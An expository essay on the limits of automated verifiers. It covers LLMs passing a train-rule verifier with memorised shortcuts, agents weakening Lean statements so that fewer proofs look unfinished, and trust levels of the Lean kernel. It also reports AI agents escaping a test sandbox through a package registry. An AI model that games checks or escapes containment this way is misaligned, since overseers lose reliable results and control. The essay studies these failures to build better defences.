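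Some tests are "flaky", meaning they can pass or fail on the same code. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests in 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, and these tests occasionally failed even the human-written fix. Two of the issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The human fixes sorted the items before returning them, but some of the models' patches did not, so they passed only when the items happened to be in the order the test required.

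Repeating a flaky test until it passes makes false accepts more likely. A wrong patch that passes one run in ten has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. Requiring several passes in a row prevents this, but also rejects more correct patches when the test is flaky for them too. Brown and colleagues got similar results in their experiment after removing the problems with flaky tests.

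### Naming the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that makes it easy to compare a weak check with a stronger one. A model is given facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and told which go east and which go west. It has to find a rule that explains the directions.

Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. One good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. In the logic language that the task uses, where `:-` means "if", the rule is:

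```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

The first verifier applies the rule to the trains in the problem. It accepts the rule if it picks out every eastbound train and no westbound ones. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. But this answer also passes:

```prolog
eastbound(train0).
```

It states only that train0 goes east. Like the lookup table that passed three sorting tests, it repeats the expected answers and would be no help with a new train. The task is to find a rule that captures the underlying pattern, but the verifier doesn't check for one.

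The second verifier renames every train and car, leaves the colours and other attributes alone, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed problem. The red-car rule still works because it doesn't use names, but the shortcut fails because no train is called train0 any more. Helff and colleagues call this isomorphic verification, since the two problems have the same logical structure. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

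They tested models on 1,000 problems, with 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. Their counts of shortcuts and genuine solutions imply the following shares of shortcuts among the answers that the first verifier accepted:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0% | under 1% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 17% | 83% | 96% |
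| OLMo-3.1 32B | 1% | 1% | 10% | 58% |

On the hard problems, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule about 3% of the time and took a shortcut on 184 of the 250 problems. Anyone relying on the first verifier would have thought GPT-5 nano solved about three-quarters of them and ranked it above GPT-5, which genuinely solved half.

GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort. The share of hard problems it genuinely solved also rose, from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort.

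Some answers simply listed the eastbound trains. Others had the form of a general rule but just listed particular cars, any of which marked a train as eastbound. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. The evidence for that is thin, because a model could produce the same answers merely by putting them in the form of a rule.

As far as is known, all the models that took shortcuts had gone through reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic verifiers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral 3 models had not, and they took no shortcuts. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and the families differ in many other ways. The training also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3, an open model from the same family as OLMo-3.1, had this training and took none, while OLMo-3.1,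 which had more of it, took 13.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model identically, except that one was rewarded by the first verifier and the other by the second. They scored both models with both verifiers throughout training.

For the model trained on the first verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250 of 500. After that, the first verifier's score kept climbing while the second's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the model trained on the second verifier, the gap stayed near zero. In this setting, a weak check was enough to produce the shortcuts, and a better check prevented them. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of puzzle, so the timing and size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

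The second verifier is still partial. An answer could describe each eastbound train in full, by the colours and loads of its cars, and say that any train matching one of these descriptions goes east. If no westbound train matched, this answer would still pass after the renaming, even though it only lists the examples. The model in the experiment apparently didn't learn this trick, but another model might with longer training.

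### Making a suite stronger

A common first step is to check coverage, meaning which lines the tests run. Yu and colleagues looked for lines that each fix could affect but no test ran, and had a language model write tests for them. But as with the lookup table, running a line doesn't show that it is right. In the Django example, the original test ran the line that set the password, and passed because the password was a string.

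Yu and colleagues therefore added mutation testing. In the traditional version, a program makes small changes to correct code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If a suite catches 95 of 100 harmful mutants, its false-accept rate for faults of that kind is about 5%. Yu and colleagues had a language model write subtler mutants that passed the existing tests but didn't properly fix the issue, then had a model write new tests to catch those mutants. With both methods, they strengthened the suites for half of the 500 tasks, while UTBoost had strengthened only 10.

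The estimate covers only the kinds of error the mutants contain. A suite that catches every swapped plus sign may still pass a program that stores the expected answers, and the estimate won't reflect this if no mutant does the same. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so a good suite should accept them. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on which mutants these were, so their assessment of the tests relies on a partial verifier.

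Property-based testing doesn't require an expected answer for each input. The programmer states a property that every output should have, and a program checks it on many generated inputs. For a sorting function, the properties could be the order and rearrangement conditions. For the train puzzles, one property is that renaming the trains doesn't change whether a rule works. A property can be very general. Opad, a tool described by Wu and colleagues, looks only for crashes and memory errors, and it rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches. But when its developers built it into a repair system, the system correctly repaired only one more bug. Property-based tests miss faults that violate no stated property and faults that appear on too few inputs for the generator to find.

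If a correct program already exists, a tool can run it and the candidate on the same generated inputs and report any differences. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, this method caught 274 of 381 patches that people had labelled wrong. It also flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled correct, of which ten turned out to be wrong and six were false alarms. The method is useful for auditing a benchmark, but ordinary work often has no correct program to compare with.

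Hidden tests make it harder to write code just for the tests, because the proposer can't see them. But they must stay out of the whole search. If a system generates 1,000 programs and keeps the one that passes the most hidden tests, it has selected for those tests even though the model never read them. Hidden tests can also leak into training data, and they still cover only some of the possible inputs.

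A language model can easily write extra tests, but it may misread the issue in the same way when writing both the patch and the tests. Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest benchmark measures how well generated test suites separate good patches from bad ones. The best system's tests failed on the original code and passed on the human-written fix in 59% of tasks. They also classified every other patch in the sample correctly, according to the benchmark's labels, in only 9% of tasks.

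Each added test can also reject a correct program. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests depended on details of the human's patch. They revised or removed those tests. Stronger suites can also slow a search, because running the tests takes time that could be used to try more candidates.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a verifier before using it to train a model. This means feeding it large numbers of generated answers, including bad ones, to see what it wrongly accepts. Fuzzing can reveal, for example, that a verifier treats printed text as proof that a program works, but it misses loopholes that the generated answers never reach, and a model in training may try a wider range of answers.

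Once a search is running, the most direct way to estimate the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is to check a random sample by hand. If reviewers check 100 and find no errors, the share is probably below about 3%, since at 3% they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. The estimate applies only to the proposer as it was when it generated those candidates, and only if the reviewers are reliable. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, groups of five professional developers judged 189 patches and were unanimous on only 118.

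### Testing the Goodhart predictions

One prediction was that wrong candidates would make up a larger share of accepted candidates on harder problems. The train puzzles strongly support this for three of the four models in the table, since the same verifier accepted almost no shortcuts on the basic problems and many on the hard ones. The exception, GPT-5, took only four shortcuts in 1,000 problems, so a weak check doesn't make cheating inevitable even on hard problems.

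The prediction also said that candidates found after more tries would be less reliable. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 software tasks in which two models wrote patches and then revised them using the results of visible, AI-written tests. Afterwards, the researchers ran withheld tests on the patches that passed the visible ones:

| Model | Passed visible tests at first | Of these, failed withheld tests | Passed visible tests after revision | Of these, failed withheld tests |
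|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) |

For each model, revision added 22 patches that passed the visible tests, but the number of such patches that failed the withheld tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. About 60% of the gain was therefore false. The number of patches that passed both sets of tests still rose slightly, so revision helped, but much less than the gain on the visible tests would indicate.

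False accepts should also cluster in behavior the tests don't cover, and the examples fit this well. All 25 of the Django patches made the same mistake on the same untested kind of password, and GenProg's patches repeatedly removed features that no test used. But researchers tend to publish their clearest examples, and none of these audits measured how many false accepts failed on inputs similar to the tested ones.

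In the controlled OLMo-3 runs, false accepts became more common during training, as predicted for searches that learn from a partial verifier. An audit would have found little difference between the two verifiers' scores at step 200 but a large one by step 500, although the verifier had not changed.

The evidence is weaker on whether better proposers get a larger fraction of their wrong candidates past a fixed suite. Across the 30 systems that Yu and colleagues examined, about 26% of patches failed the original tests, and another 15% passed them but failed the strengthened ones. If all of these patches were wrong, the original tests let through about 36% of the wrong patches. The same calculation gives 44% for the top-ranked system, 35% for the second and 40% for the third. These systems had similar scores, so comparing them can't show much of a trend. Ma and colleagues' figures give 64%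 for Claude Opus 4.8, but their auditor aimed new tests at each patch and may have found more errors as a result. A proper test of the prediction would apply the same audit to weak and strong models and correct for tasks whose tests reject valid patches.

The last prediction that applies to test suites was that tampering should stop when candidates can no longer affect the program that judges them. GenProg's PHP patches are a good test of this, because the patched interpreter ran the test script. When Qi and colleagues ran the same tests but compared the outputs with the right answers themselves, most of those patches failed. Adding more PHP tests would not have helped while the patched interpreter still ran the script.

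## What the Lean kernel certifies

Lean's kernel checks an argument that covers every case, rather than trying individual inputs. When an accepted proof misleads people, the fault is therefore usually in the statement they asked Lean to check, and occasionally in the checking software. By contrast, most wrong programs that pass a test suite do so because the suite tries too few inputs.

### How the kernel checks a proof

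The kernel accepts a proof term if its type matches the statement, which is itself a type. Here is a very short theorem:

```lean
theorem five_lt_six : 5 < 6 := Nat.lt_add_one 5
```

`Nat.lt_add_one` is a library theorem that every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) is less than n + 1. The kernel treats it as a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of n < n + 1. It checks the term in three steps:

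1. It looks up `Nat.lt_add_one` and finds that it needs a natural number.
2. It confirms that 5 is a natural number and puts 5 in place of n, so the term has the type `5 < 5 + 1`.
3. It compares this type with the statement, `5 < 6`. They look different, so it computes 5 + 1, gets 6, and accepts.

If the statement were `5 < 7`, the kernel would reject the same term because it proves a different statement, even though 5 is less than 7. A rejected proof therefore doesn't mean the statement is false.

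Acceptance establishes that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports.

People can rely on this check for far more proofs than they could read. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers and automatic provers settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. In earlier online collaborations, moderators had to review each contribution. That would have been impractical here, so contributors submitted their proofs in Lean. Someone still had to check that the Lean definitions of "law" and "implies" were right, but all 22 million questions used the same definitions.

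### From blue ticks to comparator

Lean can't check that a statement is the intended one, but the Lean reference manual describes four increasingly strict ways to check that it has a valid proof. The right one depends on whether the concern is honest mistakes or proofs designed to mislead. The manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the "malicious" category. This is sensible even when there is no intent to deceive, because a search rewarded for getting proofs accepted may find tricks that an honest user would never try.

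| Check | What it adds | What people still trust, besides the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Double blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The libraries and earlier theorems have no unfinished proofs or false axioms |
| `#print axioms` | The theorem depends on no unfinished proof or unexpected axiom | No code has added theorems without sending them to the kernel |
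| `lean4checker` | The kernel accepts the stored proofs when a separate program replays them | The stored files are well formed, and no code has changed the statement's meaning or tampered with the computer |
| `comparator` | The statement matches a trusted copy, and several kernels can check the proof | The trusted copy, comparator itself and its sandbox are sound, and the kernels share no bug |

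The blue ticks are enough for everyday work, but they can appear on a theorem that rests on an unfinished one. Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which lets an author leave a proof for later:

```lean
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

The second theorem gets its ticks because it follows from the first. The command `#print axioms result` reveals the problem by listing `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean uses to stand in for a missing proof. For a finished theorem, the list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

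- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` lets them take an element from any collection known to be nonempty, without a rule for finding it.

Any other axiom is an extra assumption. An axiom with `_native` in its name means that compiled code did part of the calculation, so Lean's compiler must be trusted too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that bugs in this use of compiled code have produced proofs of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

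A clean axiom list doesn't show what a theorem states. One Lean project on Reservoir, Lean's package index, concerns the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The project's main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, but its developer warns that the theorem is weaker than the result from OpenAI's 2026 construction, which gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. A proof of that stronger result would have the same axiom list.

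The third check, `lean4checker`, runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a tactic added without a kernel check. However, a Lean file can run code on the computer that builds it, so a malicious file could tamper with the computer before the recheck begins. GenProg's patched PHP interpreter similarly interfered with the script that tested it.

Comparator is designed for that situation. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the statement but no proof, and another person or a model supplies a solution file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do, and exports the results as data. It then checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, so it rejects a solution that changes the meaning of a symbol to make the theorem easier. It also checks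 that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and finally sends the exported proof to the kernel.

This works only if the challenge file fixes the whole question. Some challenges leave a blank for the answer:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The blank is meant to be filled with "true" or "false". But a solution can fill it with `RiemannHypothesis`, and the theorem then states only that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so Reservoir advises a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge has such a blank.

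Software outside the kernel can fail too. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let one tactic report success for a theorem that never reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such "proofs" among those reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. They expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward, but three cases are too few to tell whether this model had learned to exploit the bug or triggered it by chance. Under its stated rules, comparator should reject such a file, because the solution must contain a theorem that the kernel has accepted and here that theorem was missing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless doubt that comparator addresses this bug.

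In July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a soundness bug, meaning that it could accept a proof of a false statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that a malicious program could get a proof of any theorem past the kernel, even under comparator. Ramana Kumar discovered the bug, and version 4.32.2 fixed it. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated, recently fixed bug in nanoda. Independent kernels are therefore better protection against accidents than against an attacker who knows a bug in each. Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent checkers. Lean now ships with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, the partly verified lean4lean, and two verified kernels called con-leche and con-ron. Here "verified" means that somebody has proved facts about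 the checking program itself. Comparator's strictest setting runs several kernels on the same proof.

Even then, people have to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. They also have to trust that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. Few mathematicians doubt this, since the logic's consistency follows from that of ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets.

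### When the statement is wrong

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't say what its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems in Lean. The problem defines two sets of numbers. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. The right answer is that M lies inside N and is smaller, because N also contains 1. This is the Lean version:

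```lean
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

It looks like a faithful copy. But `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero. In this system 1 − 4 is 0, which changes the values for small b:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
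|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The Lean version of N is missing both 1 and 2. M still contains 2, so it is no longer a subset of N, and the statement is false. Doing the subtraction in the integers would fix it. Division and square roots can cause similar errors, because every function in Lean has a value for every input. Lean's main mathematics library sets both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0.

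Another mistake is to write assumptions that contradict each other. CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, includes one about an endlessly repeating word whose smallest period is N. An early formalization expressed "smallest" by requiring that the word does not repeat with any period N′ less than N. It forgot to exclude N′ = 0, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero places. No word could therefore meet the assumptions, and the theorem was true for an empty reason. A smaller theorem works the same way:

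```lean
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem states that if a natural number n is less than 0, then 2 + 2 = 5. The proof uses the fact that no natural number is less than 0. The kernel is right to accept it, and the theorem is harmless because nobody can supply such an n. But if it were labeled as a solution to an Olympiad problem, a benchmark would record a success.

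The subtraction mistake and the contradictory assumptions have opposite effects on a prover's score. A false statement has no proof, so even a prover that could solve the original problem gets no credit. A vacuous or weakened statement can produce a false accept by giving credit to a prover that couldn't solve the original problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for both kinds of mistake in five widely used benchmarks. They wrote programs that look for suspicious subtraction and division, contradictory assumptions, counterexamples and stray axioms, and ran them on 13 published versions of the benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems. The programs reported 4,833 findings. A computer could certify the defect in 398 of these, for example with a specific counterexample.

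These counts are not error rates, because the 13 versions include several copies of the same problems, and half of the certified defects (199) were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The 4,833 findings include false alarms, such as when the programs can't establish that a divisor is never zero. The programs also can't detect when a translation leaves out half of a question. One Olympiad problem requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal, but a common Lean version includes only the inequality. As a rough indication of scale, FormalMath's main version has 141 certified defects, or about one for every 40 problems.

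Language models can look for errors of meaning that the programs miss, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It detected mistranslations far less reliably than missing conditions or wrong definitions. Those two kinds of error are often easier to see by comparing the two texts.

To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 problems with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable. After the repairs, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, by contrast, repairs restored missing conditions, and the provers' scores fell.

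The earlier prediction that faulty statements should be especially common among solved problems therefore holds only for mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, because mistakes that make it false remove it from the solved problems. In a well-known example, an AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than the one he had in mind. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

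False statements can at least be detected. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) worked with an AI agent in *AI4SLT* to formalize about 30,000 lines of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on examples does on new ones. Three of the statements they asked for were false, and all three had survived several rounds of review by the AI. One used rectangles to put an upper limit on the area under a curve, which can work if the curve only falls, but this curve could also rise. Another was an either-or claim that failed for certain values, and the third lacked a necessary assumption.

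The agent never proved any of the three statements. It kept reporting `sorry` and proposing more drastic rewrites until people constructed counterexamples. The paper calls a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure, but the kernel prevented that. A true statement that is weaker than intended is harder to catch because its proof succeeds. The paper still gives good practical advice, which is to check the statement before trying again if an agent repeatedly fails to prove it.

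### Statements that drift

In a long project, a statement can also change while agents are trying to prove it. In "Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE", Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize a central part of the proof that MIP* = RE. The theorem implies that two provers who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate can convince a referee who questions them that a program eventually stops, however long it takes. The agents completed their part in 63 days, in a library of 126,367 lines of Lean, and Thomas Vidick later built on it to finish formalizing the theorem.

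When an agent got stuck, it could make a file compile by adding an assumption or weakening a conclusion. One lemma was supposed to construct a certain measurement, but an early version assumed that the measurement existed. Elsewhere, the published proof shows that two expressions are equal, but the agents had defined the first expression as the second, so the equality held by definition.

The number of `sorry` placeholders stopped tracking progress because agents could lower it by moving unfinished work into the assumptions, an example of Goodhart's law. On 29 April 2026 only one placeholder remained, but 114 of the 283 target declarations were still not fully formalized. When the agents restored the intended statements, the count rose to ten before falling to zero.

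Lu and colleagues responded with several layers of review. Agents compared the Lean statements with the published paper, and a program flagged theorems that assumed their own conclusions. The review instructions came from a protected copy, so an agent couldn't relax the rules for its own work. An axiom audit of selected theorems included 68 assertions that a theorem used only standard axioms and 228 that a theorem depended on no unfinished step. Comparator checked the main theorem against a separately written statement. Finally, one of the original paper's authors checked the main statements and, with the team, reviewed the definitions behind them down to Lean's basic building blocks.

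Kernel rejections also exposed mistakes in the published proof. For example, the paper required a parameter k to be at least md, where m and d describe the polynomials in the test, but a later step works only if k is at least 400md. The agents couldn't prove that step in Lean from the weaker condition, and the team corrected the theorem.

Few projects compare every Lean statement with the original mathematics by hand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*, compiled all 76 of their benchmark's tasks in Lean but hand-checked only selected high-risk statements.

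### Why AlphaProof can train on wrong translations

AlphaProof could learn even from badly translated problems, because it earned its reward for proving or disproving the formal statement. Either result is correct mathematics, even if the formal statement doesn't match the original problem.

A prover could disprove the Lean version of the mistranslated problem about M and N by showing that 2 belongs to M but not to N. This would mislead anyone who wanted the answer to the original question, but it is still a sound exercise, because the prover has to reason about sets and Lean's subtraction and is rewarded only if the reasoning is valid. A statement with contradictory assumptions is usually a poorer exercise, because the prover only has to find the contradiction. Too many of these statements would waste training time, but they would not teach the network invalid steps.

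Faults in the acceptance procedure do more damage. If a file declares its goal as an axiom, or a bug marks a theorem as proved when the kernel never checked it, the network receives a reward without a valid proof. Training would then reinforce the exploit, as it does with a weak test suite.

### Reading the Unique Games theorem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the written proof almost unreadable. In messages reproduced in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she complained of irrelevant citations and of earlier results used without explanation, and described the central construction as "some alien craziness". Aaronson added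 that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far.

These would be serious reasons to doubt an ordinary proof. But if the kernel has accepted the proof, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the citations and the strange construction. The reader still needs to examine the statement and the definitions it uses.

The conjecture is about colouring the nodes of a network with k colours. Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* dates it to 2002 and credits it to Subhash Khot. Each link has a rule that pairs up the colours: for any colour at either end, exactly one colour at the other end satisfies the rule. In Encyclopedia.pub's formal version, for every sufficiently small pair of positive constants δ and ε, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of network. In the first kind, some colouring satisfies at least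 a share 1 − δ of the rules. In the second, no colouring satisfies more than a share ε. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Small changes to this statement would produce a different theorem, and a reader should look for at least three of them:

- **The rules.** Suppose the definition required exactly one matching colour in one direction only. Several colours at one end could then go with the same colour at the other. The theorem would follow from results about such networks that researchers proved in the 1990s.
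- **The order of "every" and "some".** If the statement promised hardness only for some δ and ε, it would be much weaker, and researchers already knew cases of it. If it fixed k before ε, it would ask for too much. Random colouring satisfies a share 1/k of the rules on average, so when ε is below 1/k, no network with any rules belongs to the second group and there is nothing to tell apart.
- **The meaning of "NP-hard".** To prove a problem NP-hard, researchers translate other hard problems into it, and the translation has to be fast. If the Lean definition left out the time limit, the translation could solve the original problem itself and then output a ready-made network from the right group. Almost any problem would then count as NP-hard.

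A mistake in any of these places might be a single line in a definition, and the kernel would not detect it. A careful reader could write the statement independently in a challenge file and use comparator to check it against OpenAI's version. That would also show whether the proof uses any extra axioms. This requires someone who knows complexity theory and can read Lean, but it is far less work than checking the proof.

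Readers shouldn't assume that someone has done this for every result in the release. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It warns that people need to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and that in many cases, including this release, nobody had yet done so systematically. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI cautions in its own notes that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had been formalized. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, since more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

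Under the set definition, the kernel is a complete verifier for the property "this formal statement follows from these definitions and axioms" if its trusted base is correct. To conclude from the kernel's acceptance that the Unique Games Conjecture is true, someone must also read the formal statement and judge correctly that it expresses the conjecture.

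## Programs proved against specifications that leave something out

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input, which no ordinary test suite can do. But the specification may leave out part of what people need the program to do, and the real computer it runs on may violate the proof's assumptions.

### Four conditions behind a safety proof

Kang and Kim consider a proof that a program is safe, meaning that no input ever makes it do some forbidden thing. The proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if four conditions hold:

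1. The verifier is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs.
2. The theory is consistent, so its rules never lead to a contradiction.
3. The definitions are adequate, so the formal version of "safe" means what people mean by it.
4. The model fits the deployed system, so the real system can do nothing that the model in the proof cannot.

Lean's kernel bugs were failures of the first condition, and misformalizations are failures of the third.

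The second condition requires only consistency, which is enough for the following reason. Suppose a theory proves a program safe, but some input makes the program do the forbidden thing after 1,000 steps. The theory can also prove this, by tracing the program through those steps. It then proves both that the program is safe and that it isn't, so it is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so people have to assume it. But they make the same assumption for every proof, whereas the safety of each new program is a separate question.

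Pure mathematics needs the first three conditions too, but not the fourth. A theorem about prime numbers is about the numbers themselves, whereas a theorem about a program is about a mathematical model of the program, in which memory may be unlimited and every message may arrive exactly once. The real system may differ from the model, and an attacker has a reason to look for the differences.

Kang and Kim give the example of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through a package registry, a service that let them download software. The people who had tested the environment treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make the registry itself send requests. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but even a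 valid proof would not have prevented the escape if it had assumed that the registry only delivered packages.

*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that such gaps are common in distributed systems, which run on several computers at once. For example, a step that happens all at once in the model of a protocol may be split into several overlapping operations in the ZooKeeper software for speed. Checking the model can't reveal a bug that appears only when those operations overlap in certain orders.

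### Two bugs around lean-zip

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, along with proofs about it. One of its main theorems covers all data smaller than 1 gigabyte. Its conclusion, slightly shortened, is:

```lean
decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, compressing data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. This isn't a flaw in lean-zip, which has other proofs about the compression method itself. But the theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send any file.

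*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent spent a weekend in 2026 trying to break the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it saw that the code had proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs, for about 19 hours. It found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

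The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could record a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would then try to allocate that much memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. lean-zip had no theorems about its archive reader, so nobody had specified what it should do with a false size.

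The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. Computers usually keep such sizes in 64 bits, and a sum that doesn't fit wraps round to zero and continues from there. If a file gave its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, 24 + n came out as 23. The program would then reserve 23 bytes and could read far more data into them, overwriting whatever lay next in memory, which is called a heap overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed it (Lean, 2026).

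lean-zip's proofs are about what its Lean code computes, and they assume that the runtime carries out the computation correctly. The heap overflow was therefore a failure of Kang and Kim's fourth condition, and more theorems about compression would not have prevented it.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which kirancodes.me describes as the more remarkable result. The round-trip theorem probably contributed little to it. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system, which protects Lean programs whether or not anyone proves theorems about them. The tools also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so the experiment was a weak test of whether lean-zip ever returns the wrong data. The theorem is much better evidence on that question than the 105 million runs.

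### Earlier tests of proved software

CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Much of it has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011 researchers tested it with Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported 325 bugs in all, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

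Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, which had no proof. One involved the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should always give 1. CompCert gave 0 because it didn't use a signed comparison.

Two further problems came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for an offset, enough for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but the model omitted this limit. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction with an offset of −44,432 without violating its proof. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction, so the error did no harm.

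Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, which rewrite a program to make it faster and did have proofs, in about six years of processor time. Every other compiler in the study had bugs in its optimisation passes. CompCert's main developer responded to the study by extending the proof to more of the front end.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a proof that the copies stay consistent in some defined sense. They found 16 bugs:

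| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar applied an old update again when the network duplicated a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program if a signal from the operating system interrupted them |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out one request twice |
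| The protocols by which servers coordinate | 0 | |

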